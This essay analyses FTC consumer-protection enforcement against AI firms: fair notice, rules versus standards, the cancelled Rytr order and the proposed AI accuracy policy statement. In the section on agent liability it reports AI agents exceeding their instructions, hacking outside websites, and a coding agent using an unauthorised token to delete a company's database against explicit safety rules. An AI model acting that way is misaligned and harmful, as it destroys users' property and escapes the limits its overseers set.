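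File-sharing software on an employee's computer at LabMD, a small medical laboratory, had exposed a document with information about roughly 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme, and the company appealed. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order because it demanded reasonable security without prohibiting any particular act. A judge asked to punish a violation would have had no way to tell what counted as one. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly, so it did not decide whether the company had fair notice of the law. The FTC had issued its complaint in August 2013, almost five years before the ruling, and LabMD had stopped operating long before it won.

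*Wyndham* makes the constitutional version of the critics' argument hard to win, especially for a company that lied about its product. Rytr would have had a better argument. It might have spotted problems with particular customers in its usage records, but it had no warning comparable to Wyndham's three break-ins that the review tool itself was unlawful. *LabMD* would not have helped Rytr, because a ban on selling review generators is specific. It was unclear, however, which other companies the FTC would treat the same way.

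### What uncertainty does to a company

A law can give fair notice and still be expensive to follow. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) explains when that expense is justified. A rule, such as a speed limit, is given its content before people act. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, gets much of its content later, when someone applies it to a case. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to use because each driver has to guess what they mean and each court has to decide. Rules therefore make sense for common conduct that varies little, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

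By this reasoning, the FTC was right to write rules for fake reviews and impersonation, while facial recognition in drugstores was better suited to a standard, at least at first. Normally, a standard becomes cheaper to use as courts decide cases and answer recurring questions. But when nearly every case settles, companies may keep paying lawyers to guess how those questions would be answered.

Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that legal uncertainty can make companies too careful or too careless. A company unsure of the legal standard can lower its risk by doing more than the law requires. But it may also escape punishment if it does less, which gives it less reason to take care. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly extra care reduces the chance of liability and how much liability costs.

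The following example, with invented numbers, shows both effects. A company about to launch an AI product can do no testing, moderate testing or heavy testing.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm to consumers | Chance of liability | Company's expected cost if liability costs $150,000 | Company's expected cost if liability costs $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | 90% | $135,000 | $22,500 |
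| Moderate | $20,000 | $40,000 | 40% | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Heavy | $50,000 | $30,000 | 5% | $57,500 | $51,250 |

Moderate testing is best overall, because testing and harm together cost $60,000, compared with $100,000 for no testing and $80,000 for heavy testing. If a clear rule required moderate testing and the FTC always enforced it, the company would do that much testing in either case, because it would cost $20,000, which is less than even the smaller liability.

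Under an uncertain standard, the company instead multiplies the cost of liability by its chance of being liable and adds the cost of testing. When liability costs $150,000, heavy testing is cheapest for the company, even though the extra $30,000 of testing prevents only $10,000 of harm. If the company expected to earn $55,000 from the product before these costs, it would launch under the clear rule but not under the uncertain standard. When liability costs $25,000, the cheapest choice is no testing, and consumers suffer the full $100,000 of harm.

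Critics of the FTC usually describe companies that respond to unclear rules by doing too much to comply or by giving up. It is also quite plausible that companies do too little, especially since the FTC can investigate only a small share of them. First-time offenders under Section 5 normally pay no fine, and Solove and Hartzog found that in most instances companies paid nothing for a privacy violation.

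Even without a fine, liability can bring legal fees, bad publicity and a long-lasting order. Of the 154 privacy orders that Solove and Hartzog analysed, 86 had twenty-year terms. Senator Ted Cruz complained at a Senate hearing that such orders "go far beyond correcting for any alleged misdeed", according to *FTC Oversight Hearing* (2026). Small companies are probably hurt most, since they have less revenue to pay for lawyers and compliance reports.

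Low penalties weaken the claim of over-deterrence, but they also help to explain why the law stays uncertain. Solove and Hartzog pointed out that a company facing no fine has little financial reason to fight the FTC in court. When a company does not fight, no court issues a ruling that could clarify the law for others.

### The defence of general standards

Sovern argues that a list of explicit prohibitions would miss much of what dishonest businesses do, because they keep finding new ways to take advantage of people. Rules also take years to write, and he thinks it wasteful to make one when a single company is misbehaving and a lawsuit could stop it. He notes that the FTC has given meaning to "unfair" and "deceptive" largely through cases for more than eighty years, and that the economy has grown dramatically in that time. That growth is weak evidence for his view, since nobody knows how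 the economy would have done under clearer rules. His argument about new practices is much stronger, because an FTC rule on AI written in 2021 would probably have missed most of what companies were selling by 2024.

Levine is less convincing when he says that companies can always challenge the FTC in court. LabMD did so and won, but too late to save its business.

The defence of case-by-case enforcement hardly needs to rely on flexibility when the issue is deception. DoNotPay did not need a new rule to know that it should test a "robot lawyer" before comparing it to a human one. The duty not to lie about a product is much older than AI, and a company can usually meet it cheaply by testing the claim or dropping it. Some questions remain unclear, such as how much testing would support a claim that software is unbiased, but a cautious company can claim less. Punishing false claims also helps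 honest sellers, as Levine and Holyoak have argued. If buyers cannot tell a working product from a fake, they may refuse to pay a fair price for either.

Unfairness claims are harder to defend in this way because they can make a company liable for a product it advertised honestly. The company may then have to redesign or withdraw the product, and it has to judge for itself whether the product's benefits outweigh the harms other people may cause with it.

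### Levine's argument since leaving the FTC

Levine has continued to defend the use of unfairness. He spent 2025 as a senior fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, before taking up his New York post, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

*After Notice and Choice* (2025), by Khan, Levine and the FTC's former chief technologist Stephanie Nguyen, is mainly about personal data. It argues that the agency long relied on privacy notices because of an "ideologically cramped view" of its own powers, and that this reliance left the public exposed to routine data abuses. While the three were at the FTC, it instead used its authority over unfair practices to limit what companies could collect and share, and they credit this with changing companies' behaviour. In *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, the law professor Mark Lemley agreed with moving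 past notice and consent, which he thought did very little to protect privacy. But a company can accept that aim and still want to know what the limits are before the FTC sues it.

Khan told MLex that almost from the beginning she and Levine had "an investigative strategy" to take enforcement beyond deception and disclosure. Every agency needs priorities, and Levine described many of his in speeches. Still, her account fits the critics' description fairly well, because the agency's leaders had decided to change policy and carried out much of the change through individual cases.

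When Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed him, Levine called the law "a living and breathing instrument" rather than a static text, according to amNewYork's *Mamdani taps federal trade regulator*. He was talking about improving working people's lives, not about AI developers, but the remark seems to conflict with his assurance in 2024 that "the law hasn't changed". Section 5's wording had not changed, but companies also need to know how the FTC will apply it.

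### Is there evidence of lost innovation?

Critics say that this uncertainty discourages investment. Holyoak put it most bluntly in *A New Season at the FTC*, a January 2025 speech to competition lawyers, when she said the lesson of Rytr for entrepreneurs was "do not invest in innovation". TechFreedom compared the FTC's authority to a sword hanging over the AI industry, and ICLE has warned that excessive consumer protection regulation can impede innovation. These are predictions, without examples of cancelled products or lost investments.

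Business groups cite numbers when they criticize other AI laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce quoted an estimate that Colorado's AI statute could eliminate up to 40,000 jobs, and put the compliance costs of new California privacy rules at half a billion dollars. No comparable estimate has been found for the FTC's AI cases, nor has a study that links them to fewer product launches.

The Chamber also reported that nearly 60% of small businesses were using generative AI in 2025, up almost 20% in a year. That makes a general freeze unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. Most businesses that use AI do not develop it, and adoption might have grown faster without the FTC's cases. Cancelled products are also hard to count because companies rarely announce the cancellations. Withdrawn features are easier to find, so a researcher could start by checking whether other AI writing services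 dropped their review generators after September 2024.

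## Did policy under Chairman Ferguson make the law clearer?

President Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025, and the Rytr dissents soon became the agency's position. Ferguson's FTC has set aside the Rytr order, kept bringing cases over false claims about AI, and proposed a policy statement that would apply Section 5 to how chatbots answer questions. Toolmakers now know more about when the FTC will blame them for a customer's fraud. On most other questions about AI, companies still have to work out the law from individual cases and, increasingly, speeches.

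### The end of the Rytr order

In July 2025 the White House published the AI Action Plan, its programme for speeding up American AI development. In the plan, the White House told the FTC to check Biden-era investigations for legal theories that burdened AI innovation, and to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr decision of December 22, 2025 was the first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

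Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans and by then the only commissioners, concluded that the complaint had not described a violation of Section 5. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* sets out their reasoning. On the deception charge, the FTC had not alleged that Rytr made a false statement, that the tool was itself deceptive, or that the company knew or had reason to know what its customers were doing. On unfairness, the commissioners found no evidence that the tool had caused substantial injury or was likely to, and they counted the ease of producing a review as a benefit to consumers. They also found that the order did not benefit consumers, so its burden on innovation was unjustified.

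Developers can use the list of things the FTC had failed to allege as a rough test. A company can check whether its own marketing is false and whether its product has a lawful use. Knowledge is harder to assess, because the commissioners found that the complaint had not alleged it but did not decide that Rytr had none. A developer whose records show customers generating reviews in bulk still cannot tell from the decision whether those records would give it "reason to know".

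The finding about innovation is weaker. The commissioners faulted their predecessors for lacking evidence of injury, but neither law firm's account of the decision mentions evidence of lost innovation.

The FTC very rarely cancels a settlement like this. A company normally has to ask, but Rytr had not petitioned for the change, though it agreed to it. Hogan Lovells found that in the past 25 years the FTC had reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times, nearly always to modify the order. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* put the number of comparable cancellations at one or two in two decades.

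On the same day, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies about possible breaches of its rule on consumer reviews, which Levine's bureau had written. A good argument for the rule is that it let Ferguson act against fake reviews without having to decide how far a toolmaker is responsible for them.

### False claims about AI

The FTC could have brought its case against Workado under either administration. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool's model had been trained to classify only academic writing, and in tests on general text it was 53% accurate, little better than chance. The FTC announced the settlement in April 2025 and made it final that August. Workado paid no money, but it must have reliable evidence before it makes claims about the tool's effectiveness, keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement,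 and file annual compliance reports for four years.

Forkast, a news site, reported that CMG Media agreed in May 2026 to pay $930,000 over a fictitious "Active Listening" tool, and that Growth Cave had reached a $50 million settlement in January. It counted at least 13 FTC actions since the launch of Operation AI Comply and described them all as marketing cases. That description overlooks the Rytr case, but it fits Mondaq's observation that the FTC has largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do.

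These cases changed little for companies. Sellers of detection software already needed evidence for a figure like 98% under Levine, and few critics had complained that this duty was unclear.

### Levine and Mufarrige

Christopher Mufarrige, Ferguson's director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, spoke to the National Advertising Division in September 2025, two years after Levine had warned the same body about self-regulation. In the published text, Mufarrige wrote that a responsible agency must consider whether a case would bring "real world benefits as compared to the but-for world", meaning one where the agency did nothing. With a new technology, nobody knows what would happen without a case, so requiring the agency to show a benefit first will tend to favour waiting. Levine also compared action with inaction, but the FTC's restraint over online privacy had made him more afraid of waiting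 too long.

They also differ over rules. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Mufarrige said early in 2026 that the agency had "no appetite for anything AI-related" in new rulemaking, and he had warned against "bureaucratic red tape". Coyer (2026) reported in *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* that the bureau would concentrate on other matters, such as children's privacy. Ferguson said the FTC should not "become the general all-purpose AI regulator", according to MLex's *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*. He told Congress in April 2026 that the agency would rely on its existing powers, according to PYMNTS.

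Both directors therefore relied on bringing cases under existing law, though Levine also used rules. If the problem with Levine's approach was that companies could not tell in advance what the law required, a promise to write no AI rules does not fix it. Mufarrige's policy mostly reduces the number of things the FTC is likely to sue over. Companies may worry less about lawsuits as a result, but still have no better idea of what Section 5 requires.

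The FTC also still tries to hold companies responsible for fraud committed by others. Mufarrige (2026) told an advertising law symposium in March that the agency was taking action against firms that help dishonest merchants use the payment system. This is compatible with Ferguson's dissent if those firms know, or have reason to know, what the merchants are doing. But the FTC will have to keep deciding how much a supplier should notice about its customers, and AI developers will have to keep track of those decisions.

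### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

The White House made the most ambitious attempt to explain the law in advance. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, gave the FTC ninety days to publish a policy statement explaining how the ban on deception applies to AI and when it overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

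The day before the deadline, TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter to Ferguson and Meador, cited an order from Trump's first term that had told agencies to treat guidance as non-binding "both in law and in practice" and to take public input where appropriate. On July 1, more than three months late, the FTC published a proposal by a 2-0 vote and asked for comments.

The proposal is based on implied claims, an ordinary part of deception law. A company that advertises an AI system as helpful or suitable for a task may lead customers to believe that the system is designed to give them the best answer. If the company has secretly steered the system towards some other objective, that belief is false and the company may have deceived them. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* explained that the proposal is more lenient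 towards "hallucinations", false statements that AI systems produce because of technical limits. A company can reduce its risk by clearly disclosing the steering.

The FTC then applied this to Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems. The FTC believed a company might suppress a correct result to avoid that liability. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* noted that obeying Colorado's law would be no defence to a federal deception claim. The FTC went further and described such a state law as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. This means that federal law displaces state law even though Congress never said so, for example because nobody could obey both.

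Suppose a developer sells small landlords a tool for ranking rental applicants, and adjusts the rankings so that they do not disadvantage one ethnic group. If the developer advertised the tool as picking the most reliable tenants and did not disclose the adjustment, the FTC could call that deceptive. But the developer could satisfy both laws by telling landlords about the adjustment. The proposal's advice about disclosure therefore undermines its argument for preemption, at least where a clear disclosure is practical.

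Free-market groups were also unconvinced. ICLE thought the discussion of preemption was so brief that it might mislead companies and courts, and that implied preemption was a poor fit for the FTC Act. It saw some value in explaining more clearly the narrower point that obeying state law is no defence to a Section 5 claim. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, published by TechFreedom, was more sympathetic. He agreed that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers gave it objectives they would not expect. He supported several parts of the proposal but thought others departed significantly from the FTC's usual analysis. ACT, which represents app developers, asked the FTC to require evidence of a material misrepresentation in each case, so that ordinary design choices and safety measures would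 not count as deception.

Critics objected on civil-liberties grounds that the proposal would require the FTC to decide what a truthful answer is. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked the agency to withdraw it. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, wrote that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), a joint filing by those two groups and EFF, argued that "accuracy" is poorly defined for language models. A wrong date is easy to identify, but there is no single accurate summary of an argument about abortion. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, added that the proposal identified no false advertisement or deceived consumer and ignored Supreme Court decisions protecting speech in new media.

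The FTC says it is concerned with conduct that contradicts what companies have told consumers, so in principle it only has to compare a product with its advertising. This argument is convincing when a company has promised neutral answers and secretly built in a political preference, but much less so when the company has promised only that its chatbot is "helpful", because the FTC then has to decide for itself most of what that promise means.

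The proposal fits awkwardly with Ferguson's own record. In 2024 he objected that the FTC could not point to a misleading statement by Rytr. The new theory does depend on what a company says about its product, so he has not simply reversed himself. But he subtitled his September 2024 speech "Resisting the Temptation of Using Consumer Protection Law to Solve Other Problems". When his FTC announced the 2026 proposal, it invited complaints about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" and connected the proposal to the president's goal of American dominance in AI. The Consumer Federation of America, which also wanted the proposal withdrawn, accused the agency in its *CFA Letter to FTC Regarding Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) of following a political agenda and exceeding its legal powers.

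Moriarty (2026), a former adviser to Khan, argued in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the proposal offers little support for preemption but sets out an aggressive theory of deception. That theory would be useful to a future Democratic majority. It would cover a chatbot that secretly steered users towards its owner's products, or kept them talking longer than they needed, at least as well as one with a hidden political purpose.

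The comment period closed on July 31, and by early December 2026 the FTC had not issued a final version.

### Who is responsible for an AI agent?

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had gone beyond their instructions and hacked outside websites. Ferguson rejected that account at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25. He said he would resist "anthropomorphizing" the software, according to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026). Ferguson said companies had announced that agents broke loose, but the audit trails showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should face the consequences.

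Ferguson's remarks in Austin can be reconciled with his Rytr dissent. In 2024 he wanted proof that the supplier of a useful product knew, or had reason to know, of a customer's wrongdoing before the supplier was held responsible for it. In Austin he was talking about people who direct a tool themselves. OpenAI both built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so there was no separate customer whose intentions it needed to know.

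The analogy is less helpful when several companies are involved. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) described an April 2026 accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent sold by Cursor and running an Anthropic model hit a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but PocketOS had left the token where the agent could access it. The cloud provider's system did not ask anyone to confirm the deletion.

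Ferguson's account of obedient tools does not fit this case, because nobody at PocketOS ordered the deletion. To hold one of these companies responsible, the FTC would probably have to show that the company made false safety claims or failed to take reasonable precautions. Levine's FTC had argued the latter in its case against Rite Aid. Under the reasoning of the 2024 dissent, the FTC would also have to ask what Cursor and Anthropic knew, or had reason to know, about how customers were using their products.

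Brinsa pointed out that no rule, statute or court decision supports Ferguson's remarks. Companies are likely to act on them anyway. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, concluded that the chairman's emphasis on audit trails "creates a de facto federal standard", under which companies will need permanent records of who authorised each task and with what permissions. This conclusion reads a great deal into a comment about evidence. Still, lawyers used to infer duties from consent orders in much the same way, though those orders at least came with a complaint and a vote.

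Five days after the Austin event, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). Capelouto and Gold reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) that the inquiry had begun earlier in the year and also covered METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They expected the agency to demand information within weeks. No public complaint or settlement had followed by early December. If the FTC sues, an unfairness charge would require it to show substantial injury to consumers, which could be hard if the main victims were other technology companies.

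Leading AI developers also made safety commitments at the White House that week. Zweifel-Keegan noted that the FTC could enforce them, since a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. Enforcing them would give each company fairly clear notice, because the company would have helped to write the standard. This approach also resembles the reliance on companies' own privacy policies that Levine considered a mistake.

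### What a later Commission could undo

The Rytr order was supposed to last twenty years but lasted one. Critics of Levine could fairly cite this as proof that settlements are a poor source of law, though most of what has replaced the order is no more durable.

| Source of guidance | Example | Whom it binds | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Ferguson on AI agents, 2026 | Nobody | The chairman changes his mind or leaves |
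| Policy statement | "Suppression of accuracy", still a proposal | Nobody outside the agency | The commissioners vote to withdraw it |
| Consent order | Rytr, 2024 | The company that signed | The commissioners vote to reopen it |
| Trade regulation rule | Fake reviews, 2024 | Every company it covers | A new rulemaking, which opponents can challenge in court |
| Appeals court ruling | *Wyndham*, 2015 | The FTC and companies in that circuit | A later court ruling or an act of Congress |

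The decision to cancel the Rytr order has the same weakness. It rests on two commissioners' reading of Section 5, and a new majority could return to the reading of the three who voted for the original complaint. The decision and the proposed policy statement also followed White House instructions, so a company planning several years ahead has to consider who will be president as well as who will sit on the Commission.

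A developer that relied on the 2025 decision would have some protection if a later FTC tried to penalise it for selling a review generator. It could argue that it had no fair notice, because the agency had publicly said that such a tool was lawful without proof of knowledge. But a first case under Section 5 usually ends in an order to stop rather than a fine, so the developer might avoid a penalty and still have to withdraw the product.
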